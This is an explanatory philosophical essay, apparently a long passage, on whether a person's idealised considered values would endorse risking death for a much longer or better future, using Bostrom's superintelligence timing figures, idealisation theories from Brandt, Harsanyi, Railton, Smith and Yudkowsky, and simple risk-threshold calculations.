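# Whether a Person's Considered Values Would Endorse Risking Their Life for a Better Future

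## The question and its three cases

Some people say they would accept a chance of dying for the sake of a very good long-term future, and others say they would not. Either answer might rest on a mistake, for instance about the odds, or might express something the person would go on caring about however much they learned. To tell these apart, moral philosophers imagine the person with better information, better reasoning and fewer conflicts among their desires, and ask what that person would want. This method is called idealisation, and the imagined person is the idealised self. A person's considered values are what they would value after idealisation, or what their idealised self would want for their actual self. The question is whether those values would endorse taking that risk.

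A healthy person can expect to live another 40 years. She can accept a probability p of dying at once in exchange for the prospect of a much better future, or she can refuse and go on living as before.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives figures for a gamble of this kind. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Roughly 0.07% of such people die in a year, and a constant rate that low gives an expected lifespan of about 1,400 years. The 40 years is a rounder figure, based on a world life expectancy of about 73 minus a median age a little over 30. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, readers called the 1,400 arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that it more or less was. He meant it as an illustration,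 and it serves that purpose here, though the better future could equally come from some other source.

### Who takes the risk and who gets the future

In the simplest case, the enjoyed outcome, the woman gets to live in the better future if she survives. Bostrom thinks it is wrong to compare such gambles to Russian roulette, because a player who puts the gun down is no worse off. He prefers to compare them to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will die of the disease without it. The healthy person with 40 years left is somewhere between the two. She too will die eventually if she refuses the gamble, but she risks losing decades of life rather than the months that Bostrom's patient risks.

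In *Mourning a life without AI*, Nikola Jurkovic describes a harsher version, a button with a 60% chance of killing him and a 15% chance of sending him to a utopia for billions of years. A 15% chance of even one billion years comes to 150 million years on average, and Jurkovic accepts that the expected value is hugely positive. He would still feel very scared to press it. The example shows how much a person's reaction can differ from the expected-value calculation, though Jurkovic does not say he would refuse, and fear falls short of a considered refusal.

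In the outcome for others, the woman risks only her own life, and the better future belongs to other people. If she survives, she returns to her ordinary 40 years. A volunteer in a dangerous medical trial is in roughly this position. The woman's expected lifespan falls from 40 years to 40(1 − p), which is a loss at any p above zero. The extra years that might have persuaded her in the enjoyed outcome therefore give her no reason to take the risk here.

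An author writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies argues that we should presume people capable of deciding how much risk of death they will tolerate in an experiment, even if it is far more than most would accept. The author sees such volunteers as possible heroes of transhumanism, the movement for using technology to overcome the limits of human biology. This argument is about who may decide, but a person can have the right to volunteer and still be making a choice that she would have rejected with better information.

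In the shared-risk case, a person's gamble also endangers other people, possibly everyone. Her willingness to risk her own life, whether for her own sake or for others, does not show that they are willing to risk theirs, so the question must also address their consent.

Writers can easily move from one case to another without noticing. Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes that all people now alive would take some risk of death in exchange for immortality, and he points out that they already take risks every day for lesser pleasures. He thinks this supports developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) even at a substantial risk of human extinction. But his belief is about the enjoyed outcome, and he uses it to support a conclusion about the shared risk. He also offers no survey to support the belief,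 and "some risk" could be as small as one in a million.

Bostrom's surgery comparison invites the same step. A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that a failed operation kills one patient, while the failure Bostrom has in mind would kill everyone and prevent every later generation. Bostrom replied to a related complaint that one can study the tradeoffs without settling who should decide. That is fair, but the step from one patient to everybody still needs an argument.

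Even when the answer is "accept" in both cases, the acceptable level of risk can differ. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-off risk of deploying superintelligence with the risks that accumulate while humanity waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take. On his analysis, selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even larger risks.

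### Risking death and choosing it

Accepting a chance of death differs from choosing certain death. Someone who drives across town for dinner accepts a tiny chance of a fatal crash, but nobody infers that she would trade her life for the meal. If death is certain (p = 1), she cannot enjoy the outcome herself, and acting for the benefit of others becomes outright self-sacrifice. A person can therefore consistently accept the gamble at a low p and refuse certain death, so we can infer very little from her refusal about whether she would accept a 1% risk.

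Between the extremes, averages are a poor guide to what people choose. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them immediately, and that they might still refuse if heads added an extra year. For someone with 40 years left, the flip with the extra year is worth 40.5 years on average, slightly more than she has now. At least two explanations fit a refusal. The years after the fortieth may matter less to her than the first 40. Or she may value all the years equally but, because of her attitude to risk, give immediate death more weight than its probability and badness alone warrant. Her refusal doesn't show which explanation is right, and neither attitude is obviously a mistake.

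### What is good for her and what she values

Suppose the gamble is in her interest. Bostrom calculates that, in the enjoyed outcome, the gamble lengthens her expected life at any p below about 97%, though he warns that calling that level acceptable would be highly misleading. She might accept the whole calculation and still not want to gamble, because people value things other than their own welfare.

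In a footnote, Bostrom distinguishes a person's prudential interest, meaning what is good for that person, from the preferences they state, and he lists reasons the two can differ. An old man who loves his grandchild may want a slower, safer course than would be best for himself. Some people care about future generations. Others want glory, profit or influence, which Bostrom calls idiosyncratic reasons. People also misunderstand their own interests or adjust their answers to sound respectable.

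This list includes both misunderstanding one's interests, which is an error that information should correct, and loving a grandchild, which is not an error. Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand, and that a count of healthy life-years captures none of this. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He also allows for a broader notion of self-interest that includes the welfare of loved ones, and he suspects that concern for the young and concern for the old might then roughly cancel out across a population. They need not cancel out for an individual. For example, a mother who has small children and whose own parents are dead would have concerns mostly for the young.

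### Whose lives count

Evaluating the outcomes involves a further choice. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist, or who will exist anyway, count. On an impersonal view, the good lives of people who may or may not come to exist also count. The choice of view hardly matters when one woman risks her own life for her own future, but it matters greatly when the gamble could end humanity.

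A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compared two deals. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people are certain to die, and the other 3%, chosen by lottery, get 1,400 years. Either way, each person can expect 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, just above the 40 they started with. If only the expected life-years of people now alive count, the deals are equally good. On an impersonal view the second is far better, because its survivors can have descendants, while the first will probably leave no survivors. The commenter expected most people to find even the second deal morally reprehensible. Bostrom replied that the deals might differ in other ways too, since killing people by lottery is a different act from letting technology proceed, and some people care about unequal results as well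 as unequal chances.

A small concern for future people can change the answer a lot. The commenter who devised the two deals also reworked one of Bostrom's models, in which the danger of launching superintelligence starts at 20% and shrinks by 10% a year as safety research continues. A person who cares only about her own lifespan does best with a launch after eight months, which gives her 1,120 expected years. If she is willing to give up a tenth of those years for future generations, she can wait 11 years. The method is crude, as the commenter said, but it shows the direction of the effect and gives a rough idea of its size.

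A "person-affecting" analysis can differ from one based on what people now alive care about. Oliver Habryka argued to Bostrom that existing people care about the future of humanity, so an analysis that serves their values must include it. Bostrom replied that he was working out one stance, which he did not claim was the correct one, and that governments in practice do far more for present citizens than for distant generations. Another participant doubted that most people care strongly about the far future, citing falling birth rates and the way people spend their money. Habryka pointed to nuclear waste policies with time horizons of centuries. All of this is evidence about how people and governments behave now, which leaves open what they would value on reflection. The sceptical participant recognised this and asked, "How could we actually know what people ultimately value upon reflection?"

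### Two refusals

Two people can refuse the same gamble for reasons that deserve different treatment. Suppose the offer is the enjoyed outcome and p is actually 2%. Joan refuses because she believes p is 50%. Ruth knows p is 2%, but she refuses because she wants to finish the life she has with her husband and two children, and to her a far longer and better life does not make up for a 2% chance of leaving them now.

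If the odds were Joan's only reason for refusing, she would accept once she learned the real ones. Ruth already knows the odds, but learning other things might still change her mind. She might find out that her family would manage better without her than she fears. Or, with a vivid sense of what centuries of good health would be like, she might decide that she had mostly been afraid of the unfamiliar. She might also take all this in and still refuse.

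Jurkovic is close to Ruth in one respect. He expects his life to be much better, on average, in a world with advanced AI than in one without it, but he had still hoped to raise a family in a world like the present one. A simulation of that family life would not be the same to him. One reader answered that once people live in the better world, it will be obvious that it is better, and real grief for the old one will make no sense. This could well be right about how Jurkovic would feel, but it does not follow that his present wish is an error. People can become content with a change because they have understood something or because the change has altered what they want, and only the first looks much like learning.

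Ruth's preference may well be idiosyncratic, meaning peculiar to her. An idiosyncratic preference may rest on a mistake or may survive any amount of reflection, and we cannot tell which from its being unusual. Common preferences need the same scrutiny, because many people could share Joan's error about the odds. Acceptances, like refusals, may or may not rest on a mistake, since one person may accept because he has wildly overrated the future on offer while another has an accurate picture of it.

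There are four main positions on what considered values would endorse. The first is that a person who properly understood her own interests would accept a substantial risk, because the life she could gain is so much longer and better than the one she stakes. The second is that considered concern for humanity would lead her to risk her life for a future that other people will enjoy. The third is that a fully informed and coherent person could still refuse, as Ruth does. The fourth is that idealisation doesn't give a single answer, or doesn't give one that the actual person has to follow.

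## How idealisation separates considered values from other preferences

Joan refused the gamble because she had the odds wrong, while Ruth refused it knowing the odds. To find out whether either refusal reflects considered values, we have to decide how the idealised Joan or Ruth differs from the real one. She could have more information, more intelligence, more coherent desires or a better character. The main idealisation procedures change different things, and the choice between them can determine the answer.

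### Adding facts and careful reasoning

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person takes one of her desires and pictures, as vividly as she can, what would probably happen if she satisfied it and if she didn't. She repeats this over time, and if the desire survives, it is rational. Loeb (1995) quotes Brandt's phrase for this process, "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Brandt meant it for ordinary decisions too. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) recounts the example of a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles, who should ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

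Joan's refusal wouldn't last long, since one of the first facts she would face is the 2%. Ruth's might last. She would picture her children growing up without her, but also the centuries of good health she is turning down and her death in about 40 years if she refuses. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on his theory, describes a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 she will be in great fear of dying from lung cancer, but 60 seems too far away to worry about. If facts can extinguish her desire to start smoking, they might also change the mind of someone who refuses the gamble only because one death is near and the other is distant.

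But a vivid mental picture of dying on an operating table looks the same whether the risk is 2% or 50%, so if Ruth dwells on it every evening for a month, her refusal may harden without her having learned anything. A desire can also fade for reasons that have little to do with its being irrational. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes the procedure as an attempt to modify "idiosyncratic childhood associations", and argues that it separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones. Suppose Ruth's horror of early death goes back to losing an aunt when she was six. Repeated exposure might cure her of it, and she might be glad, but that wouldn't show that refusing had been a mistake.

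In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi relied more on the person's own judgment. He distinguished a person's manifest preferences from her true ones. Her manifest preferences are those she shows in her behaviour, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

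Harsanyi later called these informed preferences in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, where he also explained why he rejected Brandt's test. A drug addict may conclude after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, but still crave it after any amount of cognitive psychotherapy. Brandt's test would count that craving as rational, whereas Harsanyi thought the addict's considered judgment should decide. Jurkovic would be very scared to press his button, but by the same reasoning he could have an informed preference for pressing it even if he stayed scared.

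"All the relevant facts" can't include everything, because if Ruth knew whether she would survive, there would be no gamble to judge. Murphy (1999) notes that some philosophers, including Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century, imagine a person with full information, while Brandt requires only established facts. Harsanyi's version suits gambles better. He treats reasonable expectations about the future as a list of likely scenarios, with probabilities based on the best information available. In this sense, an idealised Ruth knows that 2% of people in her position die, but not whether she will be one of them.

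Harsanyi suggests two ways to discover someone's informed preferences. We can work them out from the person's other preferences, or we can look at what knowledgeable people prefer. We can be fairly confident that a patient who wants the wrong medicine for his pneumonia would want the right one if he knew which it was. The second method works well for an ordinary operation, because surgeons and former patients can describe what it's like, but nobody can describe a life of 1,400 years from experience.

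### Advice from an idealised self

A better-informed person may want things for herself that would have been no use to her before she knew more. In *Facts, Values, and Norms*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2003) starts from the fact that our wants often reflect ignorance or confusion, and that something we would regret pursuing if we knew more about it hardly seems part of our good. In the definition Loeb quotes, a person's good is what he "would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. The idealised self therefore advises the actual self. Murphy points out that, among the theorists he compares, only Railton uses what the idealised self would want the actual self to want.

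*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. An idealised Lonnie knows that clear liquids would help, and so wants the actual Lonnie to want those. An idealised Ruth, vividly aware of what centuries of healthy life are like, might be eager to have them for herself. But the actual Ruth has two children at home and would dread the weeks before the operation, so the idealised Ruth might advise her to stay as she is. She might equally tell her that the dread will pass and the risk is worth taking.

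Lonnie can also learn by accident what is good for him. If he happens to drink clear liquids and feels better, he will probably want them the next time he is ill. People can learn much less in this way from risking their lives. Those who die learn nothing, and those who survive find out what the better future is like but not whether the risk was worth taking.

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), also treats the idealised self as an adviser, but he demands more of it. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. For Smith, correct deliberation includes making one's desires coherent and unified. The person may drop a desire that doesn't fit with the rest, or acquire a new one that makes better sense of them. Elsewhere, Smith uses a squash player to show why the fully rational self should give advice instead of setting an example.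 The player has just lost and is so angry that he may hit his opponent. A fully rational version of him would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the actual player to leave the court.

The demand for coherence can reveal a problem that no fact about the gamble would. Suppose Ruth climbs mountains on her holidays, at a total risk of death of about 2% over the years, and thinks the views are well worth it. Then her refusal to take the gamble conflicts with the way she lives, and a fully rational Ruth would have to find a relevant difference between the two risks or change her mind about one of them. Coherence alone doesn't settle whether she should take the gamble or give up climbing.

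Smith also expects that fully rational people would all converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances, which can include a person's tastes. If so, Ruth and a woman in exactly her position who accepts cannot both be fully rational. Harsanyi did not expect such agreement. He thought people share most of their basic desires, such as those for health, love and security, but rank them differently. These differences can remain when everyone has the same facts, because people differ in their innate drives, experiences and social influences. He imagines Peter, who could become a good mathematician or a good historian and chooses history. An observer might show that Peter has misjudged his abilities, his chances of a job or how long his interest will last. But if Peter has made none of these errors, then even if mathematics is the more valuable subject, that is no argument against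 his choice. Nobody has carried out the reasoning that Smith predicts would lead to convergence, so his prediction can't be used to show that Ruth has made a mistake.

### The diamond in the box

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a procedure for determining what a superintelligent AI should do on humanity's behalf. He began with the example of a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without really helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, even though he decided on box A.

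Joan is like Fred. She wants to avoid a 50% chance of death but has picked the wrong option because she is mistaken about which one carries that risk. The comparison holds only for the odds, because telling Fred where the diamond is lets him get it, while nobody can guarantee Joan's survival. Ruth is like Fred only if she has some further aim that refusing fails to serve, as choosing box A fails to serve Fred's wish for a diamond.

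Yudkowsky's full proposal is to follow what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Thinking faster includes thinking more intelligently. He includes growing up further together because people form their values in the company of others, so a version of Ruth who reflected alone would be a poor guide to what she would come to think among friends. The table shows what each of the five procedures changes in a single person.

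| Procedure | Information | Reasoning | Conflicts among desires | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Established facts, pictured vividly and repeatedly | Correction by logic | Resolved only where facts or logic weaken a desire | Unchanged |
| Harsanyi | All relevant facts | Greatest possible care, in a suitable state of mind | Settled by the person's considered judgment | Unchanged |
| Railton | Full and vivid, about self and circumstances | No errors, including errors about means | Settled by what the adviser wants the actual person to want | Unchanged |
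| Smith | All relevant true beliefs | Correct deliberation | Desires worked into a unified whole | Changes only if reasoning changes it |
| Yudkowsky | "Knew more" | "Thought faster", including more intelligently | Measured, and grounds for caution | Closer to the person one wishes to be |

Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can be a poor guide, and all of them can arise with the gamble. One is *spread*, or unpredictability. Ruth's volition is spread if reflection could lead her to accept or refuse depending on which friend she talked to first. Another is *muddle*, or self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one and would complain if he didn't. Ruth would be muddled in the same way if, whichever option she chose, she would immediately be sure she should have chosen the other.

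*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the actual person. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it, as Joan would. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it became obvious in hindsight. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. Suppose an idealised Ruth, vastly more intelligent than the real one, recommends the gamble for reasons the real Ruth cannot follow. Yudkowsky would give this advice little weight. He thinks that distance and spread should weaken a "do this" much faster than a "don't do that", so an incomprehensible warning against the gamble would count for more than an incomprehensible recommendation of it. He proposed these rules for a powerful AI and was stricter about people, saying that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it.

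### Why a more intelligent self need not be more altruistic

Greater intelligence would not necessarily make a person risk more for a better future that belongs to other people. Railton discusses David Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats and steals whenever it suits him. In Railton's version, the knave knows what justice is and can tell truly just people from those who only appear just, which helps him plan his thefts. He admits that his attitude is unjust but doesn't see why that should matter to him. If he became more intelligent, he might only become a more successful knave. Railton accepts that a rational person can lack any reason to obey moral requirements.

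Harsanyi was a utilitarian who thought morality requires us to promote everyone's interests impartially, but he also concluded that no analysis of rationality can show that it commits anyone to a humanitarian morality. He allowed that a person's true preferences might include sadism, envy, resentment and malice, and he used a separate rule to exclude them when he defined the good of society. He also said each person has a second set of preferences, moral preferences, which give equal weight to everyone's interests. Someone who judges by these will give her own life the same weight as anyone else's, but only because Harsanyi defined them that way.

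Greater intelligence might widen a person's concern for others by helping her grasp more fully that they are as real as she is. Indifference to strangers often comes from a failure to imagine their lives. But understanding what someone feels also makes it easier to exploit him, as a confidence trickster does. Whether a person uses that understanding to help or to exploit depends on what she already cares about.

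Writers sometimes supply the missing altruism in their description of the idealised self. Brandt argued that people who had been through cognitive psychotherapy would choose to live under a utilitarian moral code. According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, they would choose it mainly because of a benevolence they have independently of the therapy. Harsanyi, by contrast, expected a "sensible person" to give very low priority to any desires about the distant future. Describing the idealised self as benevolent, or as sensible in Harsanyi's sense, settles in advance whether she would risk her life for distant generations, so an inquiry into whether considered values favour the risk has to leave both descriptions out.

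Yudkowsky's phrase "the people we wished we were" offers a more defensible way to add moral improvement, because it starts from a wish the person already has. In his example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but in fact Fred hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, his earlier decision would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

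A woman who is ashamed of her timidity and wishes she could do more for others could become more willing to take the risk in the same way. But not everyone who wishes to be better wishes to be more self-sacrificing. Someone who has spent 20 years nursing relatives and giving way to them might wish she looked after herself for once. If she became more like the person she wishes to be, she might refuse a risk that she would now accept out of habit.

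### Three things called idiosyncratic

An unusual answer to the gamble may rest on an error, as Joan's does, or on an unusual value that the person would keep after reflection. Harsanyi gives the example of Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. Most patients would choose differently, but there is no sign that Freud had the facts wrong. Ruth's wish to finish her present life may also be a value of this kind.

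The remaining possibility is an unusual attitude to risk. Nora, for example, knows the risk is 2% and would love to live in the better future, but refuses because she gives the worst outcome far more weight than 2%. On the standard theory of rational choice, which Harsanyi accepted, people maximise expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If death now has a value of 0 to Nora, her present life a value of 1, and the better future a value of V, she should accept whenever 0.98 × V is greater than 1, or V is above about 1.02. If she refuses, then on this theory she values a vastly longer and better life at no more than about 2% above the one she has.

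Harsanyi would conclude that Nora has no separate attitude to risk, only a low opinion of the better future. He argued that the risks people take show how strongly they want something. If a man pays $5 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000, then winning must matter to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing his $5, although $1,000 is only 200 times $5. Similarly, someone who risks his life to escape a government that bars him from university must want an education very badly.

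To check whether Nora refuses because of the risk itself or because she places too little value on the future, we can ask what she would give up for the same future if it involved no danger. If she would give up her house, career and country, she can hardly value that future at only 2% more than her present life, so the risk is the likelier reason. The check isn't conclusive, because she might have a special reason to dread dying now, such as a child who depends on her. The distinction matters because better information about the future might change the mind of someone who undervalues it, but Nora may have nothing left to learn. Whether her attitude to risk should count when other people are also in danger is a separate question.

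### Testing a preference

One way to test a preference is to see whether the person keeps it after learning the facts. This test catches errors like Joan's, but it can miss others because we can only use the facts we have. Harsanyi observed that when a person works out her informed preferences from her own best information, they will always match her actual preferences. Before anyone corrected her, Joan could have sincerely said that she still refused after considering every fact she knew. A person can also keep a preference that isn't considered, as the addict keeps his craving after learning the facts. And she can lose a preference that contained no error, as when a willing volunteer loses her nerve after watching a film of an operation she already understood.

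Another test is whether the preference is stable over time. If Ruth refuses on Monday, accepts on Thursday and refuses again at the weekend, we learn little from any one answer. But stability isn't enough, since people can hold on to an error for a lifetime. Harsanyi mentions neurotics who wash their hands many times a day from a compulsion contrary to their true preferences. Instability isn't always a defect either. Ruth might refuse now and accept in 20 years, when her children have grown up, and be right both times by her own values. A change of mind counts against the earlier preference only if her circumstances have stayed the same.

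We can also ask whether the person endorses having the preference. Harsanyi's heavy smoker smokes whenever he feels the urge, but he would much prefer to quit and has gone to a doctor for help. His wish to quit is the better guide to what he values. Ruth might pass this test easily, and say that she wouldn't want to be someone who could leave her family for a longer life. But people can deceive themselves about what they endorse too. Harsanyi describes people who adopt preferences because they are fashionable or sophisticated, and then convince themselves that the preferences are real. A man might endorse his willingness to gamble only because his friends all admire boldness. Someone might also disown a fear as cowardice even though it protects something she cares about.

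A preference that passes all three tests has a good claim to count as a considered value. The tests help much less when their results conflict. If Ruth still refuses after learning the facts, and her refusal stays stable for years, but she wishes she were braver, the procedures differ on whether her wish outranks her refusal. Yudkowsky's gives the wish a good deal of weight, while Brandt's would let the refusal stand if it survived the exposure to facts.

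### How an informed person can sacrifice herself

Some philosophers have used these procedures to define what is good for a person, as well as to find out what the person values. Mark Overvold, a philosopher, pointed out in 1980 that this definition runs into difficulty when a person most wants something for others. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, retells Overvold's story of a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college, but whose only asset is a large life insurance policy. He kills himself so that they will have the money, and the sons get their education and lead happy lives. Heathwood adds that the father knew all this would happen, and knew that if he lived he would get over his guilt and have a long and satisfying life.

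The father has clearly sacrificed himself. But suppose that the best life for a person is the one he would most want when fully and vividly informed. The father is informed in this way and most wants the short life in which his sons go to college, so that life is best for him and he has given up nothing on balance. The same reasoning applies to everyone. Self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, informed and worse for the person than some alternative. If people voluntarily do what they most want, and what they most want when informed is best for them, no act can meet all three conditions. A woman who knowingly went to certain death for future generations would, by definition, be doing what was best for herself.

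Brandt accepted the criticism and agreed that some of a person's desires must be ones that it isn't in her interest to satisfy. Overvold's own solution was to count only desires that involve the person herself. Heathwood thinks this leaves out too much. If what someone wants most tonight is for his team to win, and it does, the night has gone well for him in at least that respect, although his desire was about the team.

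Heathwood replies that there are two ways to base a person's good on her desires. One is to ask which of her possible lives she prefers, which makes sacrifice impossible. The other is to add up how far each life satisfies the desires she has during it, giving stronger desires more weight and subtracting those it frustrates. The best life for her is then the one with the highest total, even if she now prefers another. The father's long life contains decades of satisfied desires, which can easily outweigh his disappointment about the college. So the long life is better for him, and he knows it, but he still prefers the short one.

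Heathwood thinks a person can vividly understand that one life would satisfy far more of her desires and still prefer another. People put off going to the dentist although they know they will regret it, and the cause need not be weakness. He also imagines a good Samaritan who must choose between a decadent life that she will enjoy while everyone else is miserable and a life of toil that she will hate while everyone else flourishes. In neither life will she care how the others are doing. She chooses the life of toil, although she can see that the decadent one would satisfy her desires far better.

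The outcome for others is a harder test, because it involves a risk of death instead of a certainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year of the woman's life brings a balance of 10 units of satisfied desire, so her remaining 40 years are worth 400. Other people get the better future if and only if she takes the risk. Her wish for them to have it is worth 20 units if it comes true, whether or not she lives to see it. Heathwood counts the father's wish this way, although his sons start college after his death. If her risk of dying is p, she loses 400p units on average, so she breaks even at p = 5%. At 2% she loses 8 units and gains 20, so taking the risk is in her interest. At 10% she loses 40 and gains 20. She can know this and still take the risk, in which case she is making a sacrifice, at least on average.

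It may seem wrong that the woman who takes the 2% risk sacrifices nothing. Heathwood addresses a milder version of this worry with the case of Alice, who spends Friday night volunteering at a soup kitchen when she could have gone dancing. Alice has given something up if she would have enjoyed herself at the disco once she was there. But if she would have spent the whole evening there wishing she were at the soup kitchen, it is not obvious that volunteering was worse for her, and she deserves praise either way. This is persuasive for a Friday night, but harder to accept for a woman who takes the 2% risk and dies, because she has lost 40 years, however good the bet was beforehand. Heathwood's cases all have known outcomes, so to apply his account to a gamble we have to say whether we are judging the bet or the result.

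His account also gives the desires Ruth would have in future as much weight as the ones she has now. If she took the gamble and survived, she would enjoy the outcome herself and might have 1,400 years of desires to satisfy. Refusing could therefore be far worse for her than accepting, even though she is fully informed and prefers to refuse. Her refusal would then resemble the father's choice, since she would be giving up a great deal of her own good partly for her children's sake. So proving that the gamble was in Ruth's interest would not be enough to show that her considered values endorse it.

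## The view that considered self-interest would accept the risk

Unlike Ruth, many people who refuse the gamble would say they are protecting themselves, but they would be mistaken if the gamble were in their interest.

The argument that self-interest favors accepting the risk starts from the fact that people who refuse it will still die. A healthy woman who turns down a risky operation that could give her centuries of life will still die, probably in about 40 years. Dying on the operating table would be bad for her because she would miss those 40 years. By the same reasoning, dying in 40 years is bad for her if she could have lived for centuries. If she dreads the first loss and ignores the second, she may only be reacting to the one that is nearer and easier to picture.

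Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery rests on this thought. His patient's chance of dying on any given day is small, but the risk accumulates. Whether she should have the operation depends on how well she tolerates risk, how much she cares about distant years, how much better she would feel afterwards and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available. Bostrom starts with a model that ignores most of these factors and then adds them one at a time.

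### Forty years against 1,400

Suppose the woman's chance of dying is the same every year: m0 if she refuses the gamble, and m1 if she accepts it and survives. A yearly chance of 1 in 40 gives an expected lifespan of 40 years, and 1 in 1,400 gives 1,400 years, so her expected lifespan is 1/m0 or 1/m1. Let q0 and q1 stand for the quality of a year of life before and after. Refusing is then worth q0/m0 to her. Accepting is worth (1 − p) × q1/m1, because she gets the second life only if she survives. The two are equal at

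p* = 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

This is her risk threshold, the highest risk at which accepting is at least as good as refusing. If the quality of life stays the same and she can expect 1,400 years instead of 40, the threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. Bostrom also considers a more modest future in which medicine never solves ageing and she can expect 60 years instead of 40. The threshold is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

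A better life afterwards can raise the threshold, just as a longer one can. If life afterwards is twice as good, the threshold for 60 years rises from 33% to 67%, and it would be 50% even with no extra years. For 1,400 years, doubling the quality only raises the threshold from 97% to 99%.

Bostrom does not offer 97% as an acceptable risk, because the model behind it leaves out a good deal, including the possibility that later years are worth less. If 100 people took the gamble at that threshold, about 97 would die at once, and the other three would live for centuries, just long enough to offset those deaths in the average. A person can understand that average and still not care about it.

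### What the later years are worth

The formula gives the thousandth year the same value as the next one. People may not value their lives this way, since few would accept a coin flip between death and twice their remaining years. Economists represent the declining value of later years with a curve that flattens as life gets longer, and the threshold depends on how fast it flattens.

Suppose lifespans are certain, so that she lives exactly 40 years if she refuses and exactly 60 or 1,400 if she accepts and survives. If the value of a life is proportional to the square root of its length, then 1,400 years are worth about 5.9 times as much as 40, and her threshold is 1 − 1/5.9, or 83%. Value could instead level off with length, following the curve 1 − exp(−L/40), where L is the number of years and exp is the exponential function. On this curve, the next 40 years contain 63% of the value of an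 endless life, so her threshold cannot exceed 37%, however long the new life is.

She might also care less about years simply because they are further away. If she discounts the future by 3% a year and her yearly chance of dying in a given life is a constant m, that life is worth 1/(m + 0.03) to her. This is about 18 for the life she has and 33 for the one she could gain, so the threshold is 44%.

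| How she values added years | Threshold for 60 years | Threshold for 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| All years equally | 33% | 97% |
| Length to the power 0.74 | 26% | 93% |
| Square root of length | 18% | 83% |
| 3% yearly discount, constant yearly chances of death | 15% | 44% |
| 1 − exp(−L/40) | 19% | 37% |

The 97% figure is Bostrom's, and the others are simple calculations from the same choice between going ahead now and never going ahead. His own curves bend less than the square root. He cites estimates from health economics that the value of a life grows as its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85, and he uses 0.74 as his medium case. He applies the power after discounting the years and adjusting them for quality. With his medium power, a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good, the threshold is about 61%.

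He also checks his result with an exponential curve, but uses a coefficient of about 0.004, where the table's last row has 1/40, or 0.025. He concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the overall picture. That is fair for the curves he uses, but the picture does change for a person whose curve flattens six times as fast, because her threshold is 37%.

The coin flip is a poor guide to which curve a person has, because refusing it is compatible with almost any row of the table. Suppose heads gives her 81 years, double her 40 plus a bonus year. If value grows with length to the power 0.85, the gentlest of the estimates, she should accept a risk of up to about 45% for that prize, so she refuses the coin flip's 50%. But she should accept a risk of up to 95% for 1,400 years.

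Some curves flatten so fast that hardly anyone could live by them. If value grew with the logarithm of a person's remaining years, immediate death would be infinitely bad, and she should refuse any risk of it, including the risk of driving to the shops. Anyone who drives can therefore rule out that curve for herself. Choosing among the others is much harder, because the estimates come from studies of people with ordinary lifespans, who have never had to decide what a thousandth year is worth.

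Discounting and diminishing value can be mathematically equivalent. The exponential curve in the last row is exactly what we get by discounting later years at a steady 2.5%. It gives a lower threshold than the 3% discount because it assumes that a woman who refuses has exactly 40 years left, while the 3% calculation assumes she has a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. Refusing is worth less under the second assumption because she might die soon. With that constant yearly chance, a 2.5% discount gives a threshold of 49%.

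### Waiting for better odds

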